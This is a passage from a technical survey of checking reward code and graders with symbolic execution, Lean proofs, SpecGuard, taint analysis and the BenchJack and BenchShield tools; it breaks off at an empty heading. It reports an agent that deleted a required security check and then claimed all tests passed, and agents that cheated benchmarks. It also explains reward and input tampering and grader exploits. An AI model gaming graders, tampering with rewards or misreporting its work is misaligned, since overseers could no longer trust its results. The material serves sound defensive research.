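CrossHair, an open-source tool by Phillip Schanely, applies symbolic execution to Python. It needs type annotations and a contract, which states conditions on the inputs and the result. The example reward, rewritten in plain Python with its contract, looks like this:

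```python
def reward(v: float, z: float, d: float, tau: float) -> float:
    """
    pre: -3 <= v <= 3 and 0 <= z <= 2
    pre: 0 <= d <= 10 and -50 <= tau <= 50
    post: __return__ <= 10
    """
    upright = 1.0 if z > 0.8 else 0.0
    return 2*v + upright + 0.1/d - 0.01*tau**2
```

According to CrossHair's *How Does It Work?*, the tool calls the function repeatedly instead of analysing its source text. It passes in objects that behave like numbers but hold Z3 formulas, so adding 1 to such an object produces another object with a longer formula. At `if z > 0.8`, Python needs a true or false value, so the object queries Z3 to find out which outcomes are possible. If only one is possible, Python receives that one. Otherwise CrossHair picks an outcome at random, adds it to the constraints for this run and tries others in later runs. When the result breaks the contract or the code raises an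 error, Z3 supplies concrete inputs.

For this function, CrossHair may well report d = 0 first, because plain Python raises an error there. If the designer changes the condition to 0 < d, the remaining counterexamples are small positive distances. The ranges also exclude NaN. According to CrossHair's *Changelog*, the tool has tried NaN and both infinities as inputs since July 2024, so it can refute the NaN-accepting grader when no such ranges are set.

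For other values, CrossHair usually treats floats as real numbers. Since September 2024 it has occasionally used exact floating point, which the changelog describes as "often slow or impossibly slow". CrossHair can keep small whole-number powers such as `tau**2` symbolic, but it computes other powers on concrete values. For a reward with a fractional power, its result is therefore closer to a test on a sample of inputs than to a proof. The changelog also records errors in CrossHair's model of Python. Until September 2026, one of these errors made CrossHair confirm some contracts about certain arrays without warning, even though counterexamples existed.

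CrossHair's *Limitations* warns that failing to find a counterexample does not guarantee that the property holds. CrossHair can only analyse code that behaves the same way each time, which rules out rewards with random noise. It runs the code with whatever arguments it generates, and its protection against disk and network access does not cover modules written in C. This gap is serious for a grader that executes other programs.

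In *SpecPylot* (Ayon and Ahmed, 2026), language models wrote contracts for 20 small programs, and CrossHair checked the programs against them. CrossHair fully explored 16 programs with the contracts from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 15 with those from GPT-4o. The rest, including a binary search and a square root routine, had loops or many branches, and their searches ended without a verdict. The models could rewrite a contract that CrossHair had refuted, so these figures measure how often the search finished and are weak evidence of how well it finds bugs.

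*Bug Finding with Agentic Symbolic Execution* (Granberry, Ahrendt and colleagues, 2026) covers a much larger set of code, 5,406 functions from 11 web applications. CrossHair alone could execute 4.5% of the functions, because most of them called a database or a framework that it couldn't follow. Starting the framework first raised the share to 29.5%. It rose to 81% after an AI agent wrote stubs, which are stand-ins that return symbolic values within the limits the real database enforces.

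Reward code faces the same obstacle when it reads positions from a simulator or calls PyTorch. A stub for the simulator could return a symbolic height between 0 and 2. CrossHair would explore only one path if the height were fixed, and many of its counterexamples would be impossible states if the height were unbounded.

Even with the stubs, CrossHair explored only 3.6% of the functions exhaustively within its time limits. It reported violations in 2,113 functions, and an AI audit judged that 241 of these, about 11%, had real bugs. Most of the other reports came from stubs that allowed impossible data, badly written contracts or faults in CrossHair. Simulator rewards have less text handling and fewer outside calls than web applications, so these rates may not apply to them, but checking them will still depend on good stubs and contracts. A contract that is too weak is more dangerous than one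 that is too strict, because the tool can then miss a bug without any warning.

Most of the bugs that CrossHair found involved unusual inputs that a check failed to reject. In one, the code checked that a string contained only digits before converting it to an integer. The superscript ² passes Python's `isdigit` test but makes `int` fail. A grader that parses numerical answers the same way would crash on it.

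Granberry and colleagues also had the same language model, Claude Opus 5.5, look for bugs by reading the code. It found 1,824 confirmed bugs, compared with CrossHair's 221, including more that produce wrong results without crashing. But CrossHair found 45 bugs that both this reading and the model that wrote the contracts missed.

Language models can also replace the solver. AutoExe, the tool in *Large Language Model Powered Symbolic Execution* (2025), cuts a function into slices that each cover some of its paths and has a model judge whether a property holds on each one. On one function, CrossHair stopped without finding a violation, and the model wrongly judged that the property held when given the whole function. Given the slices, it correctly identified one where the property failed. A model's judgment that a property holds is not a proof, so AutoExe can suggest violations but can't certify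 a bound.

Researchers have also used CrossHair in training. *Integrating Symbolic Execution into the Fine-Tuning of Code-Generating LLMs* (2025) describes using it to generate test inputs for 2,402 programming tasks, then using those inputs to train a model that scores code. The paper states that CrossHair explores all execution paths, which is a stronger claim than CrossHair's documentation makes.

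CrossHair is under active development but still alpha software, with a release on 23 October 2026 (Schanely, 2026, *crosshair-tool 0.0.112*). Its experimental `search` command can look for the inputs that score best on a chosen objective, such as the reward. It returns the best input it has found but, unlike νZ or OptiMathSAT, doesn't prove that no better one exists.

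## Machine-checked proofs about graders, written by AI models

Rice's theorem rules out a tool that settles a question about every program, but not a proof about one particular program. Checking a finished proof is easy even if finding it was hard. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. A small part of it, the kernel, checks each step of a proof against a fixed set of rules, so a reader has to trust the kernel but not whoever wrote the proof. The drawback, according to *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (2025), is that the proof's author must supply every detail, including those that look trivial to a person.

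Undecidability affects only the search for a proof. A program that tries all possible proofs in order of length will find one if it exists and will otherwise run forever. People and language models search more cleverly, but they have no guarantee of success either.

For the guarded version of the example reward, the theorem to prove would be:

```lean
theorem reward_bound (v z d tau : ℝ) (hv : v ≤ 3) :
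    2*v + (if z > 0.8 then 1 else 0 : ℝ)
      + 0.1 / max d 0.05 - 0.01*tau^2 ≤ 10
```

The proof repeats the interval calculation. An automatic solver can do this alone, so Lean is worth the effort only for harder properties. One is a bound on the running average avg = 0.9·avg + 0.1·r, for which interval analysis with widening gave a limit of 10 and symbolic execution never finished. In Lean, one can state that avg never exceeds 9 and prove it by induction. The average starts at 0, and if avg and r are both at most 9, the next average is at most 8.1 + 0.9 = 9. The proof requires coming up with the bound of 9, and language models can now often do that kind of step.

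### What AI has done to the cost

Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes the largest machine-checked proof written by AI models so far, which covers the classification of finite simple groups. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Over 24 days, Axiom's staff directed dozens of AI agents that rewrote it in about 43.1 million lines of Lean. The work exposed 34 noteworthy deviations from the published record that the team had to resolve.

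Proofs about programs have become easier to produce too. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, tested AI agents on CLEVER, a set of 161 small programming problems. Each problem requires a system to write a formal specification from an English description, prove it equivalent to a human-written one, write the program and prove that it is correct. The best systems in the original evaluation completed one problem. The newer agents completed up to 59, and up to 96.2% of the problems whose human-written parts were sound. These programs are much closer in size to a reward program than the group theory is.

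### How SpecGuard certifies a bad test

*SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) calls a coding task conflicted when no program can satisfy both its written description and the tests that grade it. An agent that follows the description then fails, and the easiest way to get the reward is to cheat. In one example, an agent facing a corrupted test deleted a login security measure that the description required, then reported that all tests passed. SpecGuard tries to prove that a task is conflicted before an agent starts work on it.

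It uses three language-model agents:

1. The SpecAgent reads the description and the codebase, with the tests hidden. It writes a Lean function, `Spec.run`, that calculates the intended output for any input.
2. The TestAgent translates the tests' assertions into Lean, with instructions not to judge or repair them.
3. The Certifier writes a connector. For each test, this code builds the input that the test describes, passes it to `Spec.run` and compares the result with the value the test demands. If the specification can't represent the test, the connector returns "unsupported".

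The tests stay hidden from the SpecAgent because a specification based on a corrupted test would probably repeat the error.

One task concerns Django, a web framework whose date code `Y` should print years with four digits. The SpecAgent wrote a function that pads the year with leading zeros to four characters. Biyani and Dvijotham had altered a test to expect 001 for the year 1. `Spec.run 1` returns 0001, so the comparison fails. The theorem in the certificate is that the connector supports every test case and that at least one case fails. Lean proves it with a single command, `decide`, which has the kernel evaluate the functions. The models therefore write definitions and don't search for a proof.

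Biyani and Dvijotham express the general claim as

¬∃f. Spec(f) ∧ Test(f)

which means that no function f satisfies both the formal specification and the formal tests. In the Django case, any f that agrees with `Spec.run` returns 0001 for the year 1 and so fails the test. This reasoning needs `Spec.run` to have exactly one right output for each input. If a description allows a list in any order, the SpecAgent still has to pick one order, and a test that expects another order would appear to conflict with it. The certificate would then be a valid proof of a false alarm.

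### Results on altered and real tests

Biyani and Dvijotham took 349 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real GitHub issues in Python projects, and altered the tests to contradict the task descriptions. They compared SpecGuard with GPT-5.6 Sol acting as a judge. The judge could read the code and tests, and its verdict was the majority result of five runs. All figures are percentages of tasks.

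| System | Conflicts detected | Detected with a Lean certificate | Conflicts declared fine | Inconclusive | False alarms on unaltered tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpecGuard, Claude Fable 5 | 72.8 | 49.6 | 6.6 | 20.6 | 4.0 |
| SpecGuard, Claude Opus 5 | 70.5 | 47.0 | 4.3 | 25.2 | 3.4 |
| SpecGuard, Kimi K3 | 58.5 | 47.9 | 8.6 | 33.0 | 12.0 |
| SpecGuard, GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.0 | 51.1 | 8.1 | 34.9 | 6.0 |
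| Judge, GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.2 | none | 39.8 | 0.0 | 2.3 |

Detections without a certificate rest on running the Lean specification and seeing it disagree with a test.

With the same model, the judge detected slightly more conflicts than SpecGuard and raised fewer false alarms. SpecGuard seldom declares a conflicted task fine, but the benefit depends on how the user handles inconclusive results. Letting those tasks through would miss 43.0% of the conflicts, slightly more than the judge misses, while holding them back would stop about 92% of conflicted tasks and about 24% of unaltered ones. SpecGuard cost $0.26 per task, compared with $0.84 for the judge's five runs.

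The researchers also collected 22 real conflicts by searching GitHub for phrases such as "wrong assertion" in reports from January to September 2026. SpecGuard flagged nine, eight of them with a certificate. It reported no problem in one and returned "inconclusive" for twelve. Since every case contained a real conflict, this small test can't measure how often SpecGuard raises false alarms in practice.

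### From doubting the proof to doubting the translation

A certificate is a proof about the Lean specification and the Lean tests. The kernel can't check whether these match the English description and the Python tests. Biyani and Dvijotham examined 99 wrong verdicts and found that 69% came from the connector, 20% from the specification, 8% from the translated tests and none from proof checking.

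An auditor with professional Lean experience examined 60 certificates, 15 from each model, and judged 52 faithful, 2 weak and 6 spurious. All 30 from the two Claude models were faithful, compared with 12 of 15 from GPT-5.6 Sol and 10 of 15 from Kimi K3. The sample contained only certificates for tasks that the researchers knew to be conflicted. A user doesn't know which tasks are conflicted, so 52 of 60 is probably optimistic.

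One audited certificate had no connection to the test. The altered test required saving a figure to raise an error, but the specification's output type couldn't represent an error. The Certifier therefore wrote a connector that returned "fails" whatever the test required, and the kernel accepted the theorem. The verdict happened to be right, but the same proof would have worked against a correct test.

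In 51 of the 349 tasks, the altered test checked behaviour that the description doesn't mention. The right answer for these tasks is "inconclusive", but GPT-5.6 Sol produced a certificate in 32.0% of runs on them. It presumably based the missing rule in its specifications on the existing code or general knowledge, either of which could be wrong.

*Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) defines the translation of an informal description into a formula as correct if the formula allows exactly the behaviours that the user intends by the description. No program can check this because, as Lahiri argued, only the user knows what they intend.

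A wrong translation can also be easier to prove than the right one. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives three Lean versions of the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. Lean accepts all three as well-formed statements, but one is false and another is trivially true because it has two quantifiers in the wrong order. The same slip is possible with a reward bound:

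- ∃B ∀x r(x) ≤ B means that one limit B holds for every input x.
- ∀x ∃B r(x) ≤ B means only that each reward is at most some number, and it is true of any real-valued function, since B can be r(x) itself.

The unguarded example reward violates the first statement and satisfies the second.

Division can also make a proof about reward code misleading. Lean's standard mathematics library defines x/0 as 0, so in a direct Lean copy of the unguarded example, a robot exactly on the goal gets a reward of at most 7. Lean's kernel would accept a proof that this reward never exceeds 10, although the PyTorch program returns infinity.

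In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model makes mistakes when it translates an issue into a formal specification. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote specifications for 500 SWE-bench issues, and a panel of three language-model auditors passed only 56% of them. Most of the rejected specifications were correct for the functions they covered but left out others that the issue required. The model resolved 85.0% of the issues without a specification and 95.1% when given a correct one, but writing its own brought no gain.

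Checking a specification against a human-written one can miss errors. SpecGuard's specifications were provably equivalent to the human references on 180 of 187 problems in another benchmark, VERINA. In CLEVER, however, Sosso and colleagues found arguable errors in 80 of the 161 human-written specifications, and the benchmark's authors accepted every finding. Sosso and colleagues also point out that two specifications that no program can satisfy are equivalent, so a proof of equivalence does not show that any program can satisfy them.

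In *claimcheck*, Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) test whether a formal statement matches its English requirement by translating it back. One model puts the statement into plain English without seeing the requirement, and a second model compares the result with the requirement. On 3,234 pairs in four formal languages, the average of the success rates on faithful and unfaithful pairs was between 87.9% and 93.1%. This was 4.2 to 6.0 percentage points better than a single model that saw both the requirement and the formal statement and had the same hints. The advantage shrank with stronger judge models. In the part of the benchmark written in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, ordinary verification would have caught none of the 182 faulty specifications, because each came with a correct proof.

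The kernel can have bugs too. According to the release notes of Lean (2026), a fix on 22 July removed a bug that let a malicious program make the kernel accept a proof of any theorem. Patrick Hulin had found it with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. Six days later Lean fixed another. Checking a proof with independent kernels offers some protection, because a disagreement between two of them exposes a bug, but Ramana Kumar showed that one proof could exploit bugs in two kernels at once. Such bugs matter most when a grader rewards a model for each proof the kernel accepts, because training could then favour proofs that exploit them.

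### What a simulator reward would need

For a simulator reward, proving a conflict would be much easier than proving that none exists. In the guarded example, an upright robot standing still on the goal gets 3 per step, and one running in circles ten units away gets 7.01. An agent given only the aim, "reach the goal and stay there", could write the rule that the first state must get a higher reward than the second. Another agent could translate the reward function into Lean, which would refute the rule by calculating the two rewards. The only fact needed about the physics is that the robot can reach both states.

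A proof that a reward has no fault of a given kind has to cover every state the simulator can produce. Physics engines are large native programs, so whoever writes the proof would have to assume a range of states and justify that range separately. The Lean copy of the reward would also have to match the PyTorch code in how it rounds, handles NaN and combines tensors of different shapes. Ma and colleagues faced a similar gap between Python code and its formal copy. They ran an executable version of the copy against the real function on at least 100,000 generated inputs, which is strong evidence that the two match but not a proof.

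Nobody seems to have published a Lean certificate for a simulator's reward code. TorchLean's *Reinforcement Learning Stack* provides some of the groundwork. It has separate layers in Lean for executable code, specifications and proofs, and it supports Gymnasium environments.

Two older projects proved properties of the model behind a reward instead of the reward's code. In *Reward Shaping from Hybrid Systems Models in Reinforcement Learning*, Qian and Mitsch start from a formally verified model of a vehicle. They derive a condition φ that an action must meet to be safe in the model, and turn it into a number Q(φ) that measures how safely the action meets it. They prove that φ holds if Q(φ) is positive and fails if Q(φ) is negative. In the basic version, the reward includes Q(φ) only when the action is unsafe, so this term never rewards an unsafe action. The total reward can still be positive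 if the reward for progress outweighs the penalty, and the proof depends on the simulator behaving like the model.

In *MoveMo*, Mallozzi, Pardo and colleagues wrote the reward for a car-racing simulator as six state machines with a total of 21 states. They rounded the car's signals to a limited set of values and used UPPAAL, a model checker, to verify properties in every state. A tool then converted the model into a monitor that gave the rewards during training. One property was meant to ensure that the total reward is positive when an undamaged car is in the middle of a straight road and close to its target speed. As printed, the formula applies only when the speed error is below 10 and the target speed exceeds the current speed by more than 10. If "speed error" means the gap between those two speeds, no state meets both conditions, and UPPAAL would confirm the property whatever the reward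 was.

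## Tracing which variables a reward reads

Some of the recorded faults, such as Ant's unconditional healthy bonus and Pusher's outdated distance terms, concern what a reward depends on. A proof that these rewards stay within their bounds would have succeeded without revealing the faults.

Taint analysis tracks dependence. It marks, or taints, data from a chosen source and follows the mark through the program to see whether it reaches a chosen sink. Security engineers use it to find out whether untrusted data can reach a sensitive operation. For example, *Taint Analysis via Heap-Aware Propagation* (Su, Navas and Gurfinkel, 2026) treats user-controlled inputs as sources and logging calls as sinks. For a reward program, each simulator variable is a source and the returned number is the sink.

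### How marks spread

The basic rules follow the data:

- After `x = expression`, x carries the marks of every variable in the expression and loses its old ones.
- Storing a value in a field or array marks that location, and reading the location passes the mark on.
- A call passes marks from the arguments into the function and from the result back to the caller.
- A sanitizer, an operation that the user has declared safe, removes the mark.

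These rules cover explicit flows, in which a value is copied or calculated from another. In the plain Python version of the example reward, the height z takes a different route:

```python
upright = 1.0 if z > 0.8 else 0.0
return 2*v + upright + 0.1/d - 0.01*tau**2
```

The variable `upright` receives one of two unmarked constants, so a tool that uses only explicit rules reports that the reward depends on v, d and tau but not on z. The influence of z is an implicit flow, because z only decides which constant the program assigns. To catch it, a tool needs another rule that copies a condition's marks to every variable assigned under that condition. In the tensor version, `(z > 0.8).float()`, the comparison returns a value like any other operation, so a tool that passes marks through comparisons finds z without the extra rule.

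Many security tools, including the one by Su and colleagues, follow only explicit flows. Such a tool would miss much of what a reward does, since thresholds and conditions are common in reward code. Watching the program run does not solve the problem. If the code sets `bonus = 0` and then changes it to 1 only when z exceeds 0.8, a run with z = 0.5 never executes the second assignment, so `bonus` is not marked as depending on z.

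### Why sound rules report too much

The formal counterpart of "z has no influence" is non-interference. Fan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Hardware Information-Flow Tracking for Pre-Silicon Security Testing*, define it for circuits, and the definition carries over to a reward r. If x is the variable in question and u stands for all the others, x does not interfere with the reward when

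∀u ∀x ∀x′: r(u, x) = r(u, x′)

In words, changing x alone never changes the reward. The height fails this test, because with v = 0, d = 1 and tau = 0, a height of 0.5 gives a reward of 0.1 and a height of 1 gives 1.1.

Sound taint rules over-approximate influence. If two runs that differ only in x return different rewards, the rules must mark the reward with x. They may also mark it with x when changing x never changes the reward.

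A rule that ignores values can mark a result as dependent on a variable that doesn't affect it. If a program gives a bonus when `healthy or stop_on_fall` is true, and the setting `stop_on_fall` is always on, the bonus is constant, but a simple rule still marks it as dependent on health. Likewise, the simple rule for products marks `0.0 * force` as dependent on `force`. For the `or`, a more precise rule would drop the dependence on one side when the other side is true.

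Rules can also miss relationships between values. Suppose `up` is 1 when the robot stands and 0 otherwise, and `down = 1 - up`. The term `up * down * force` is always zero, because either `up` or `down` is zero. Each step of the calculation looks like a real dependence, so even value-aware rules can mark the term with both height and force.

Fan and colleagues find that most false alarms in their field come from the first cause. Precise rules slowed simulation of their largest processor design by a factor of 144. Their tool starts with crude rules and refines only those that produce false alarms, which cut the average slowdown across their designs from 34.65 times to 1.79 times without losing precision. A reward function has so few operations that a tool can use precise rules everywhere without becoming too slow.

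A designer can settle the remaining alarms with a solver. The designer gives it two copies of the reward formula, with the same u but different values of x, and asks for a case where the results differ. If the solver proves that no such case exists, x has no influence on the reward. Without a solver, the designer can draw random pairs of values for a variable and compare the rewards. For z, drawn evenly from 0 to 2, a pair falls on opposite sides of the threshold 48% of the time, so a few tries are usually enough to reveal its influence.

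Because the analysis over-approximates, a missing mark proves that a variable does not affect the reward, which is a fault if the designer meant it to. A mark shows only that the variable may affect the reward. It may be a false alarm for a variable that should have no effect, and it is only weak reassurance for one that should. For example, a contact force used only in a dead term would keep its mark under simple rules, and the designer would need the two-copy query to show that it has no effect. None of these checks measures the size of an effect, so they would still report a dependence on contact force if the contact cost were too small to matter.

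### A list for the designer

For the example reward, with a contact force added to the simulator, the result might look like this. A tool can fill in the second column, and the designer has to supply the rest.

| Variable | Does it reach the reward? | Intended way to change it | Other ways the robot might change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| speed v | yes | run | fall forwards |
| height z | yes, through the threshold | stand up | lie on top of an obstacle |
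| distance d | yes | walk to the goal | push the goal closer, if it can move |
| torque tau | yes | move economically | rest a limb against its mechanical stop |
| contact force | no | step softly | not relevant until the reward reads it |

The last row is a fault only if the designer wanted soft steps. The third row may be a fault in the environment, since the reward formula is right if the goal does not move. To check whether the robot can move the goal, a tool would have to follow marks from the action through the physics engine. In practice, the tool would probably have to assume that the action affects everything in the simulated world. The designer could then declare exceptions, such as a goal fixed to the floor.

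The list is more useful if it records when the program read each variable. If a designer marked only the state after the physics step in Pusher, neither distance term would carry the mark, which would prove that both ignore the outcome of the action. In AntMaze, separate marks for the old and new goals would show that the reward on arrival uses the new goal.

### When the agent can reach the reward itself

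An unintended route matters most when the agent gains by taking it. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) develops a theory of such gains. It distinguishes the intended reward from the observed reward, which is the number the agent receives. In reward function tampering, the agent changes the reward program, its parameters or the feedback that trains it. In input tampering, the agent corrupts the program's input but leaves the program intact. The paper's hypothetical example is a self-driving car that stops driving after finding a GPS fault that makes it appear to have arrived.

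The theory uses causal influence diagrams, in which squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for rewards and circles for everything else, and arrows show what can affect what. An agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can do so and the event raises the observed reward. Influencing a variable can therefore be an instrumental goal only if the variable lies on a directed path from a decision to a reward. As with taint analysis, a path shows only that influence is possible, because a variable may not depend on every variable with an arrow into it.

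Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) proved in *Agent Incentives* that a graphical test for such incentives is sound and complete. "Complete" means that whenever a diagram passes the test, some environment with that diagram has the incentive, so no test that uses only the diagram could rule out the incentive in more cases.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate function tampering with a grid in which an agent pushes diamonds and rocks to a goal area. The reward is

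R = θ_d · (diamonds in the area) + θ_r · (rocks in the area)

The designer wants θ_d = 1 and θ_r = −1, but the program starts with the wrong values and rewards rocks. If the agent visits the user's square, the user corrects both values. Each parameter also has its own square on the grid, and stepping on that square switches the parameter between −1 and 1. An agent that maximises observed reward sets both parameters to 1 and collects everything. Its actions affect the reward through the objects, as intended, and also through the parameters.

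One remedy is for the agent to judge its plans by the current parameters, Θ_k at time k. It then maximises the sum of R(S_t; Θ_k) over future states S_t, instead of the sum of R(S_t; Θ_t). Its behaviour depends on how it predicts its own later actions. If it expects them to follow the parameters in force at the time, it has a reason to protect the current ones, so it avoids the user and gathers rocks. If it plans as though the current parameters governed all its later actions, no path runs from its action through the future parameters to the reward it is maximising. It then neither avoids the user nor tampers with the parameters, and it gathers diamonds. This result assumes that the parameters have no direct effect on the world and that the reward depends only on the state. Everitt and colleagues propose countering input tampering with rewards based on the agent's beliefs about the world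 or on its whole history of actions and observations.

In most simulators the reward's parameters lie outside the simulated world, so there is no path from the agent's actions to those parameters. A training script can create one by accident. For example, if the script raises the weight of a penalty whenever a robot performs well, the robot's actions affect the weight, and the robot can keep it low by performing badly.

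The theory excludes agents that exploit a badly chosen reward without interfering with it. The boat in CoastRunners, for example, collected its points through the game state, which was the intended path. Whether an agent is tampering also depends on which part of the environment counts as the reward process, and a person has to decide that.

### Obstacles in Python code

Reward code often reads everything from one large object. *MLREF* (2026), a system in which language models write reward functions, instructs the model to use variables that begin with `self.` and warns it against using the inputs of the environment's functions, which "may be name aliases". Both the single large object and the aliases make taint analysis harder.

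If a tool keeps a single mark for a whole object, marking one field marks them all, and a reward that reads any field appears to depend on every field. Tools that track fields separately can still lose the distinction. In an example by Su and colleagues, a C program stores a block's identifier, its size and a buffer in one object. The program writes to the buffer at an index the analysis can't predict, so existing methods merge all the fields, and the identifier appears to depend on user input. Su and colleagues instead record a range of positions for each access and merge only the ranges that overlap. On 197 programs, this removed 3.9% of the warnings and added 0.8% to the running time. The same approach would suit a state tensor whose first three columns hold position and whose next three hold velocity. Fixed slices would stay separate, but a calculated column index would merge every column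 it might select.

Aliasing means that two names refer to the same memory. In PyTorch, `height = state[:, 2]` creates a view, not a copy, so a later in-place change to column 2 of `state` also changes `height`. A sound tool has to mark every name that might share the memory, so it marks too many when it can't determine which names do.

Calls to native libraries cause both false alarms and misses. *Preserve the Vulnerability, Break the Alert* (2026), which tests the widely used analyser CodeQL, explains that taint tools rely on hand-written summaries of how each library function passes marks, instead of analysing the library's code. If a function has no summary, the tool treats it as passing on no marks. So if a reward gets the robot's tilt from an unsummarised rotation function, the tool reports that tilt doesn't affect the reward. This is a false alarm for a designer looking for missing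 variables, and a miss for one looking for unintended routes from tilt to the reward.

A wrong summary is worse, because nobody expects an error there. Kishor, Nicolet and Dodds (2026), in *Soundness Checking of Taint Flow Models*, have a language model write the summary and a separate algorithm check it. Take an invented helper, `penalty(force, stats)`, which returns a cost and also updates a running average in `stats`. A model might summarise it as "force flows to the result". The check would go like this:

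1. List every conceivable flow between the function's inputs and outputs, and remove those in the summary. The remaining flows, such as force to `stats`, must not occur if the summary is sound.
2. Try to rule out each one cheaply. Nothing can flow into memory that the function never writes, or out of an input that it never reads.
3. If some flows remain, trace the marks inside this function only, work out what the functions it calls would have to guarantee, and check those functions in the same way.

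Here the helper writes to `stats`, so the check fails and reveals the missing flow. An analysis without that flow would overlook that today's force affects tomorrow's reward. Kishor and colleagues tested 97 summaries from six large Go programs and proved them sound for 93% of the methods they covered. With the summaries, the taint tool also proved nine security properties on which it had previously run out of time, and it raised no additional false alarms.

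The proofs assume that the program has no unsafe memory operations, no reflection (code that inspects and changes itself) and no conflicts between parallel threads. They also do not cover implicit flows. One of the fast checks relies on Go's fixed types, which Python lacks, so the method would need considerable work before it could check summaries for reward code.

Taint analysis can be precise in a narrow domain with good specifications. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, used a language model to describe 1,033 reusable automation components, then traced untrusted text through 13,392 workflows. They confirmed 496 of their tool's 519 warnings as exploitable. That figure doesn't measure how many vulnerabilities the tool missed.

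### Graders that share a computer with the agent

A simulated robot can only send actions, but a language model agent can also edit files, run commands and sometimes use the internet, and its grader may read the results. The path from action to reward then includes files, processes and logs as well as variables.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, built BenchJack, which directs a coding agent to search a benchmark for ways to score without doing the tasks. It maps where the grader handles data that the tested agent controls, looks for eight classes of flaw and then builds a working exploit. It found 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks, and its exploits reached near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving a task. Fixed rules help BenchJack with easy cases, such as a grader that calls `eval` on the tested agent's output, but they don't reliably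 find errors in the grader's logic, so the language model has to read the code.

Patching worked only on benchmarks with a sound design. On four benchmarks, repeated rounds of attack and repair cut the share of exploitable tasks to below 10%. On others, such as SWE-bench Verified, a new exploit worked after the patch because the agent could still influence the environment that produced its test results.

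*BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) treats the problem as taint analysis over the whole evaluation. It models a run as a fixed sequence of setup, the agent's work, handover of the result, grading, collection of the score, and release of logs or feedback. Seven conditions, I1 to I7, must hold during the run.

| Condition | Requirement |
|---|---|
| I1 observation | hidden tests and answers stay hidden from the agent |
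| I2 authority | the agent cannot change anything that belongs to the grader |
| I3 handover | only declared files pass from the agent to the grader |
| I4 provenance | the score comes from the trusted grader's output |
| I5 failure | a crash, a timeout or malformed output never counts as success |
| I6 release and reset | logs, feedback and leftovers from earlier runs reveal nothing protected |
| I7 adequacy | passing the check means what the task intends |

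Zheng and colleagues wrote the first six as a finite model in the specification language TLA+ and explored it with a model checker. Safe configurations never reached a bad state, an honest solution remained possible, and unsafe configurations were meant to produce counterexamples. This checks the model's logic but not whether a real container enforces it.

The static pass runs before any agent does. It builds a graph of the task's files, programs and permissions and spreads four marks through it: agent control, protected information, failure and stale state. The pass reports a path if, for example, the agent-control mark reaches the grader's files or the protected-information mark reaches the agent. A declared submission may pass to the grader, but it keeps its marks if it contains executable code. Language models add facts that a parser can't extract, such as that a setup file contains an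 answer. They may add edges to the graph but not delete any.

Zheng and colleagues tested the pass using more than 31,000 public agent runs from three benchmarks. Three annotators labelled the records of 456 runs and found cheating in 314 (69%). This is not an estimate of how often agents cheat, because the corpus includes runs in which someone had prompted the agent to cheat. The first attempt to cheat usually followed legitimate work, and its median position was 60% of the way through a run.

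The test measured how many of the exploits' chains each scanner could recover from the task files alone. A chain is the ordered list of conditions that an exploit broke.

| Benchmark | Scanner | Whole chains found, five runs combined | Whole chains found, average run | Links with the exact channel named, five runs combined | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillsBench | BenchJack | 25% | 25% | 27% | $3.34 |
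| | BenchShield | 88% | 73% | 67% | $2.15 |
| ClawsBench | BenchJack | 94% | 94% | 56% | $2.04 |
| | BenchShield | 100% | 95% | 78% | $1.91 |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | BenchJack | 23% | 19% | 16% | $5.91 |
| | BenchShield | 77% | 66% | 43% | $2.05 |

BenchShield's recall of 77–100%, against 23–94% for BenchJack, combines five runs and counts a link as found if the class of fault is right. For 43–78% of links, BenchShield named the channel the agent had used. The comparison also favours BenchShield somewhat, because Zheng and colleagues switched off BenchJack's exploit construction and translated its findings into BenchShield's categories. ClawsBench is an easy case, since its twelve tasks are variants of one environment. The comparison includes no false-alarm rate.

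### Paths that exist and paths that agents used

A vulnerable task can have honest solutions. In one Terminal-Bench task, agents had to work out which billing records belonged to the same customer, and the answers were available online. One agent solved the problem from the records and another copied the answers. Both received full reward, and the static pass gives the same report for both runs because both agents could have copied the answers.

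BenchShield's run-time pass looks for evidence that the agent used the path. The evaluation system records events such as a file changing or a score arriving, and a checker updates the state of the model after each event. Language-model auditors judge questions that the events can't settle, and each auditor sees only the evidence for its own question. The pass ends in one of four verdicts: checked, path exposed but not used, violation by the agent, or inconclusive.

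Zheng and colleagues tested this on 60 tasks, chosen because the static pass could not attribute the exploit to the agent. For each task, they planned an honest run with no exposed path, an honest run with one, and a replayed exploit. Of the 180 planned runs, 144 were possible.

| Type of run | Checked | Exposed, not used | Violation | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, no exposed path | 34 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
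| Honest, exposed path | 0 | 37 | 3 | 10 |
| Exploit | 0 | 2 | 50 | 8 |

The reported accuracy of 96% is 121 correct verdicts out of 126, which leaves out the 18 inconclusive runs. Counting those as failures lowers accuracy to 84%. The system marked no exploits as "checked", but it wrongly flagged three honest runs.

A language model that saw only the task, the agent's transcript and the score was right 36% of the time on 40 trajectories, which is worse than chance on a yes-or-no question. The sample differs from the 144 runs, so the gap between 36% and 96% is only a rough measure of what the recorded events add. Checking the recorded events takes under two minutes and doesn't need a language model. With the auditors, a verdict costs $5–$10.

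A similar check in a simulator needs much less tooling. If the robot might be able to push the goal, the designer can log the goal's position and flag any episode in which the goal moved but the environment's own code didn't move it.

### What BenchShield cannot see

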